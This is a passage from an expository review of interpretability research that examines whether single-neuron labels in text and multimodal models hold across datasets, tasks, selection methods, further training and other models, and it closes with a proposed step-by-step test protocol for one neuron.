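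The swap exaggerates the neuron's share because it makes the neuron favor the wrong answer instead of just removing its contribution. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, setting the neuron to the neutral midpoint would have reduced the preference by about 26%. That is still a lot for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands. The replacement values also occur naturally.

It is less certain what the neuron represents. It might represent whether the statement is true, or it might represent the word the model is about to write, since Ahmad and colleagues also report that words for truth or falsity are among those the neuron promotes or suppresses most. Asking the model to answer "A" for true and "B" for false, and then switching the letters, would help distinguish these possibilities.

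## Whether a neuron's concept holds across inputs, tasks and models

The truth neuron in Llama-3-8B might depend on how the question is phrased, and a similar doubt applies to every neuron label. "Stable" can mean at least seven different things, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

| What changes | How a "church" neuron could fail |
|---|---|
| Strength of activation | Its strongest activations come from churches, its medium ones from castles |
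| Images of the concept | It fires on Gothic cathedrals but not on wooden chapels |
| Dataset | It responds to churches in holiday photos and to rib cages in X-rays |
| Task | It is active when the prompt asks for a caption but not when it asks a yes-or-no question |
| Selection method | One method ranks it first for "church", another ranks it near the bottom |
| Further training | It responds to something else after a hospital fine-tunes the model |
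| Model | A model trained from other random starting weights has no matching neuron |

If a neuron labelled "church" fails tests on castles, chapels, X-rays or yes-or-no questions, the label is wrong or should be narrower, such as "Gothic churches in photographs". If methods for selecting neurons disagree, the evidence for the label is less reliable. A neuron without a match in another model may still be a church neuron in its own model, but its label can't be applied to the other model.

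### One coordinate, three meanings

The best-known failure comes from BERT, an older text model from Google. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single "neurons". Here "neuron" loosely means one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence.

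Coordinate 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from the website Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and its top sentences from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing label.

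Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for the coordinates, 27 of 33 for random directions, and only 4 of 29 for randomly chosen sentences. The average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets lie in largely separate regions, so the sentences at the edge of a region will often share a theme whichever direction we look in. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in France are all near Dunkirk, and the ten northernmost in Japan are all near Wakkanai. The towns in each group have a lot in common because they are close together, even though latitude doesn't mean "near Dunkirk".

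Part of the effect may also come from differences in activation strength. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of dataset pairs. In the other pairs, one dataset's top sentences activated the coordinate less than the other's, so the two "meanings" may correspond to strong and medium activations.

Some coordinates kept a loose meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a coordinate's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. The trend ran in the same direction in all four datasets for only about 1.6% of pairs, but chance would produce almost none.

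Coordinates did no better than random directions in this study, as we would expect without a privileged basis. Feed-forward neurons might do better. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token should behave more consistently than most. Its evidence is that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection. This is a weak test, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for neurons that are most active in one kind of text.

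No one seems to have published a repeat of the BERT experiment on a multimodal language model. It would be easy to do with LLaVA on holiday photos, X-rays, satellite images and scanned documents. In the photo descriptions that Xu and colleagues used, one text neuron is highly active on the first word of every sentence. Sentences in such descriptions tend to start with one of a few words, such as "The" or "In", so other kinds of text would be needed to tell whether the neuron responds to the position or to those words. Random directions would be a useful control here too, because if their top photos are as easy to describe as those of neurons, then being able to describe a neuron's top photos is not evidence that it carries a concept.

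### Testing a description in both directions

A description of a neuron can fail in two ways. It may cover inputs that don't activate the neuron, or it may leave out inputs that do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both errors for the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had described. Their measures were

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate}}{\text{inputs that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate}}{\text{inputs that activate}}$$

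Suppose we test a "church" neuron on 10,000 photos, 100 of which show a church. It is active on 95 of the church photos and on 285 photos of castles, town halls and railway stations.

| Description | Photos that fit | Fit and activate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Old public buildings | 475 | 380 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The label "churches" has excellent precision, but three out of four photos that activate the neuron don't show a church.

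Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original study. They count about 1,700 such neurons, while others report 1,000. To measure precision, they used GPT-3.5 to generate sentences containing words that fit the description. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, then used GPT-3.5 to check whether that text fit the description.

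Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the inputs that fit a description failed to activate the neuron, and half of those that activated it didn't fit. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia. The descriptions still matched their own neurons far better than random neurons, for which the F1 was zero.

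The test was somewhat strict because it counted any activation above zero. If a neuron responds strongly to weekdays and very weakly to a thousand other words, the explanation "days of the week" would have poor recall, even though it describes most of what the neuron contributes. Reporting recall separately for weak, medium and strong activations would solve this.

Among the 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they didn't indicate which descriptions were good. However, all 300 had high scores, which leaves little room for a correlation. The original scoring used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. So the description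 will almost always get a perfect score, even though its precision is only 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carried the concepts that GPT-4 had named. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced neurons' activations with those recorded when the prompt named a different year. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to match. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks, with numbers as a partial exception. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words did much better, but only when hundreds were replaced together. No single neuron changed an answer on any task, though that is a demanding standard.

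### Scores that miss bad descriptions

The way a study scores descriptions determines which of these errors it can detect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures of animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A very common check is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

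They then checked 18 scores with two tests. The first randomly deleted half of the correct labels, as if the description were too narrow. The second doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap between labelled and activating inputs, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

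Correlation passed only when the inputs were a fair sample. With 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, it detected the extra labels for just 60% of real neurons, compared with nearly 100% otherwise. As with the year 2001, a small random sample usually misses the extra labels. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, doubling its labels adds one more input in a thousand, and 25 random inputs have only a 2.5% chance of including any of the added ones.

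This weakens most of the existing scores for multimodal models, including the correlations that Xu and colleagues computed for top samples and, to a lesser degree, feature scores based on a mix of activating and random samples. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored correct and incorrect labels for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. Correlation on a fair sample separated correct from incorrect labels best, scoring 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while correlation on top and random inputs scored only 0.66.

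Even a label that scores well may depend on which images are in the dataset. To measure this, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 new collections from one collection of images, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and labelled every neuron on each one. The table shows how often a neuron's most frequent label came up, on average, for two labelling methods and three image classifiers.

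| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| NetDissect | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

In ConvNeXt, NetDissect typically gave a neuron its most common label in little more than a quarter of the runs. Some of this variation is harmless, because the labels can be near-synonyms. When the researchers changed the number of images, one neuron's label switched between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which could all describe the same photos of shop fronts. Another neuron's label switched between "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", which are harder to treat as near-synonyms.

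Resampling detects only instability caused by chance. All 100 collections come from the same source, so BERT's coordinate 221 might be labelled "meanings of songs" in every run on Quora questions.

People can also test a description on new images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) asked participants to predict where in an unfamiliar picture a feature would be active, and to describe what it represents. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six image models. CLIP, SigLIP and two versions of DINO were generally less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. Multimodal models often use encoders like CLIP and SigLIP, so the result is relevant to them, but it doesn't show how well people would interpret neurons in the language model.

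### The same photos under four tasks

Different tasks often use different pictures, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the pictures. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 12,000 photos for four tasks. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL had to answer a question about each photo, read text marked with a blue box, write a one-sentence caption, and pick the right caption from a list by answering "yes" or "no" to each candidate. The researchers used 7,000 photos to find neurons, 2,000 to tune their interventions and 3,000 to test the results.

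Their method, HONES, starts with attention heads. For each task, they replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much worse the model did. They kept the 30 most important heads in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen. Next, they computed every neuron's direct push toward the right answer at the last token of the prompt, much as Pan and colleagues did for nouns. Finally, they disturbed the important heads one by one and measured how much of that push disappeared:

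$$I = \sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; c - c_h)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the neuron's push toward the right answer in the intact model, $c_h$ is its push when head $h$ is disturbed, and $w_h$ is that head's share of the total importance. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photos.

Suppose a neuron pushes toward "cat" with a strength of 3. Disturbing head A lowers this to 1, a drop of 2. Disturbing head B raises it to 4, which counts as a drop of 0. If the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the neuron's score for this photo is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. A neuron that pushes with a strength of 5 whatever the heads do scores zero. The method therefore filters out neurons that are always active, such as the punctuation neuron that kept appearing in the lists for nouns.

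The table shows how much performance fell, as a percentage of the original score, after the researchers switched off the top 1% of neurons for each task.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5: selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Qwen2.5-VL: selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 27.3% | 0.9% | 36.5% | 2.5% |
| Reading text | 19.0% | 1.6% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Captions | 19.8% | 2.3% | 24.8% | 3.3% |
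| Choosing a caption | 7.4% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.2% |

For LLaVA, the first row means a drop in accuracy from 65.2% to 47.4%. The neurons clearly affect accuracy on photos that weren't used to choose them. A larger LLaVA with 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

Amplifying neurons had a smaller effect. The researchers learned a separate multiplier for each neuron in a selected group and left the rest of the model unchanged. This raised LLaVA's question-answering accuracy from 65.2% to 67.3%, while tuning random neurons instead raised it only to 65.3%. Without further tuning, the same multipliers also raised accuracy on GQA, another question set, from 61.0% to 61.6%.

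### What the shared neurons have in common

Wang and colleagues then grouped the selected neurons by the tasks they had been selected for. Most were selected for only one task. For every task, however, switching off some smaller group of neurons shared with other tasks did more damage, and that group was the same in both models.

| Task | Most damaging shared group | LLaVA: shared group off | Neurons for this task only off | Neurons for all four tasks off | Qwen: shared group off | Neurons for this task only off | Neurons for all four tasks off |
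|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Questions, choosing a caption | 10.7% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 14.8% | 4.1% |
| Reading text | Questions, reading text | 9.8% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Captions | Questions, reading text, captions | 14.3% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Choosing a caption | Questions, choosing a caption | 6.3% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

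Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered performance by at most 2.3%, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the damage. But each task has seven shared groups, and the table shows only the one that lowered performance most when switched off. Switching off most of the others had little effect, and switching off some of them improved performance.

Neurons that matter for several tasks may carry concepts. A neuron that stands for cats should help a model answer "What animal is this?", write "a cat on a shoe" and reject a caption about a dog. A neuron that matters for just one task is more likely to relate to the format of the answer. A few worked examples in the study are consistent with this. Neurons specific to choosing a caption promoted words like "Yes" and "Match", while a group shared across tasks promoted "trains" and "tracks" for a photo of trains.

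However, we would also expect neurons that help with answers in general to be shared, and the ranking favors them because the score is an average over 7,000 photos with many different answers. If a cat neuron loses 3 units of push only on photos of cats, and cats are the answer in 4% of the photos, it averages 0.12. A neuron that loses 0.5 units on every photo averages 0.5 and ranks far higher. The top 1% may therefore contain few neurons with a narrow concept, even if the model has many.

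So a neuron shared across tasks may still carry a single concept, but the sharing is little evidence that it does. To find out, researchers would have to compare one shared neuron's responses to photos of cats and photos of other things under all four prompts. If it responds more strongly to cats every time, the label holds across tasks. If it responds most strongly to whatever the answer is about, it is something like an "answer" neuron.

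In one of the study's experiments, the researchers painted over the text in the photos but kept the task and the rest of the scene the same. The damage to LLaVA's captions from switching off the group of neurons shared by questions, reading and captions fell from 14.3% to 4.4%. The damage from switching off the group shared by questions and captions alone rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. The same reversal occurred in Qwen. This is compatible with neurons that respond to writing, but it also means that a list of "caption neurons" depends on the photos.

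The study also repeats the group test on photos and questions from other datasets and reports the same pattern. The largest falls for the four tasks are 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%, identical to Qwen's figures in the main test, even though that test used different photos and all the selected neurons. One of the tables probably contains a copying error, so the repeat is weak evidence until someone checks the figures.

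### When selection methods disagree

If two methods both find "the neurons for captions", they should find many of the same ones, but few studies report the overlap. Li and Subramani found a 16% overlap between two ways of estimating contributions in text models. HONES has been compared with seven other methods on the damage they cause, but not on which neurons they pick.

The damage varies so much that the lists must differ in important ways. On LLaVA's questions, it ranges from 3.2% for a ranking by entropy to 20.8% for a gradient-based method, compared with 27.3% for HONES. Leaving the attention heads out of HONES, with everything else the same, reduces the damage to 10.2%.

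These comparisons are not entirely fair to the competing methods. Huo and colleagues used entropy to find neurons that fire mostly in one subject area, but the version in the HONES comparison picks neurons that fire on about half of all inputs, which is nearly the opposite. In the table, three competing methods also have exactly the same results for reading text in both models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

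Low overlap has several possible explanations, with different consequences for the labels:

- The methods may measure different things, such as what a neuron responds to and which words it promotes. Both can then be right, but the label should specify which of the two it describes.
- Thousands of neurons may have nearly the same score, so that small changes in the method move them above or below the cutoff. Both lists are then samples from a larger group, and no neuron in it deserves to be called "the" church neuron.
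- One of the methods may be picking up noise.

To tell these apart, researchers should first measure how consistent each method's results are. They could split the photos in half, run the method on each half and compare the lists. A 35% overlap with another method is good agreement if the method repeats only 40% of its own list, but a real disagreement if it repeats 95%. By chance, two random lists of 1% of LLaVA's neurons, about 3,523 each, would share about 35 neurons. The researchers could then switch off the neurons that only one method found. If that does no more damage than switching off random neurons, the other method correctly left them out.

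Methods can also identify the same neuron but label it differently. Yan and colleagues found that, for neurons in the same network, NetDissect tends to give concrete labels and CLIP-Dissect more abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

### Further training and other models

A neuron's position in one model doesn't identify the matching neuron in a separately trained model. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, the model works exactly as before. Two models trained from different random starting weights could therefore both have a neuron that responds to churches, but in different positions, so researchers have to find matches by comparing activations.

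Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons from different models. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they consistently had a close match in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation, and they fell into a small number of families.

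The other 95% or more of neurons may still carry meanings. One model might have a single neuron for churches, while another spreads the concept over twenty neurons. Both models then represent churches, but the first model's single church neuron is an accident of training. A universal neuron is better evidence that training favors a particular unit, though two models could also learn a neuron that mixes the same concepts, such as doughnuts and carrots.

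*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and switching them off made the models' predictions clearly worse. Over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, so a neuron that has a match in other models usually keeps one. Such neurons probably also keep their meaning, although a matched group could in principle change together.

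Both studies are about small text models. For multimodal models, the more pressing question is whether a neuron keeps its meaning when developers train a text model to handle images. Neurons can be matched by number in this case because, for example, LLaVA-1.5's language model starts out as Vicuna. If the language model stays frozen, as in the combination of BEiT and GPT-J, its neurons keep promoting the same words because their weights don't change. There is little evidence about what happens when the language model is trained further. Two teams found the same bicycle neuron, with nearly the same words, in different descendants of LLaMA-2. This suggests that a neuron can keep its meaning, but it is only one case, and the match was found by chance.

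Researchers could test directly, with little compute, whether neurons keep their meaning after multimodal fine-tuning. They could run Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 on the same text and compute the correlation between each neuron's activations in the two models. They could also compare the neuron's output vectors before and after fine-tuning. A high correlation would show that the neuron kept its meaning for text, but not that images activate it for the same reason, because Vicuna never received visual tokens. Testing that would require comparing the photos and words that activate the neuron in LLaVA.

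### A test for one neuron

The following protocol would establish that one neuron in a multimodal model represents churches, within a stated range. The pass marks are judgment calls, but researchers should set them before looking at the results.

1. State the claim. This includes the neuron's layer and number, how to calculate its activation, the level and sign that count as active, and what counts as a church. It also includes the kinds of image, the prompts and the model versions that the claim covers. Divide the images into separate sets for finding the neuron, setting thresholds and testing.
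2. Label the neuron using images from its whole range of activations, then repeat the labelling on 100 resampled collections. At least 90 should give "church" or a synonym.
3. Measure precision on at least 200 new church images from each of three sources, such as holiday photos, drawings and film stills. Measure recall on at least 200 activating images from each source, spread over weak, medium and strong activations. Include castles and town halls. Precision and recall should both reach 0.8 in every source, since a good average can hide a failure in one of them.
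4. Repeat the measurements on the same images with different tasks, including a caption, a yes-or-no question and a choice between lettered answers. The neuron should pass under each.
5. Change this neuron alone. Replace its activation with its value for the same photo with the church edited out, and measure the probability of the right answer. The effect should be larger than for 99% of a few hundred control neurons from the same layer with similar activity. It should also be at least five times as large for churches as for other objects.
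6. Select neurons for "church" with a second method that uses different information. The neuron should be in its top 1%.
7. Run the tests again after further training and, for claims about other models, on the closest match in each of them. A failure here limits the claim to the original model.

The number of images follows from a standard formula that Yan and colleagues apply to neuron labels. With $n$ relevant images, a measured share is within

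$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true share, except with a probability of at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 images, $r$ is about 0.1, so a measured precision of 0.8 means that the true value is very likely above 0.7. If churches appear in one photo in a thousand, a random collection would need about 200,000 photos to include that many. Searching for the best of 1,000 possible labels on the same images raises the requirement to about 530 relevant images, because some wrong label is likely to do well by luck.

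Separate test images matter for the same reason. If someone ran the fifth step on every neuron in LLaVA-1.5, about 3,500 would beat 99% of the controls by chance. A single candidate chosen beforehand has about a 1% probability of doing so.

No published study has applied all of these steps to a single neuron in a multimodal language model, but most of them have been tried before.

| Part of the protocol | Study that comes closest | What is missing |
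|---|---|---|
| Separate images for finding and testing | Wang and colleagues (HONES) | A test of single neurons |
| Whole range of activations | Goh and colleagues, for CLIP's Trump neuron | A language model |
| Resampled labels | Yan and colleagues | A language model |
| Precision and recall on new inputs | Huang and colleagues | Images |
| Several datasets | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Images and feed-forward neurons |
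| Several tasks on the same images | Wang and colleagues (HONES) | A test of any particular concept |
| One neuron changed, with natural values | Ahmad and colleagues, for the truth neuron | Images |
| Agreement between methods | Pan and colleagues, Sato and Takagi, for the bicycle neuron | A planned comparison |
| Further training and other models | Gurnee and colleagues, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Training on images |

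Computing time is not the main obstacle, at least for labelling the neurons. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, labelling them 100 times took only about 30% longer than labelling them once, because the slowest step, running the images through the networks, was needed only once.
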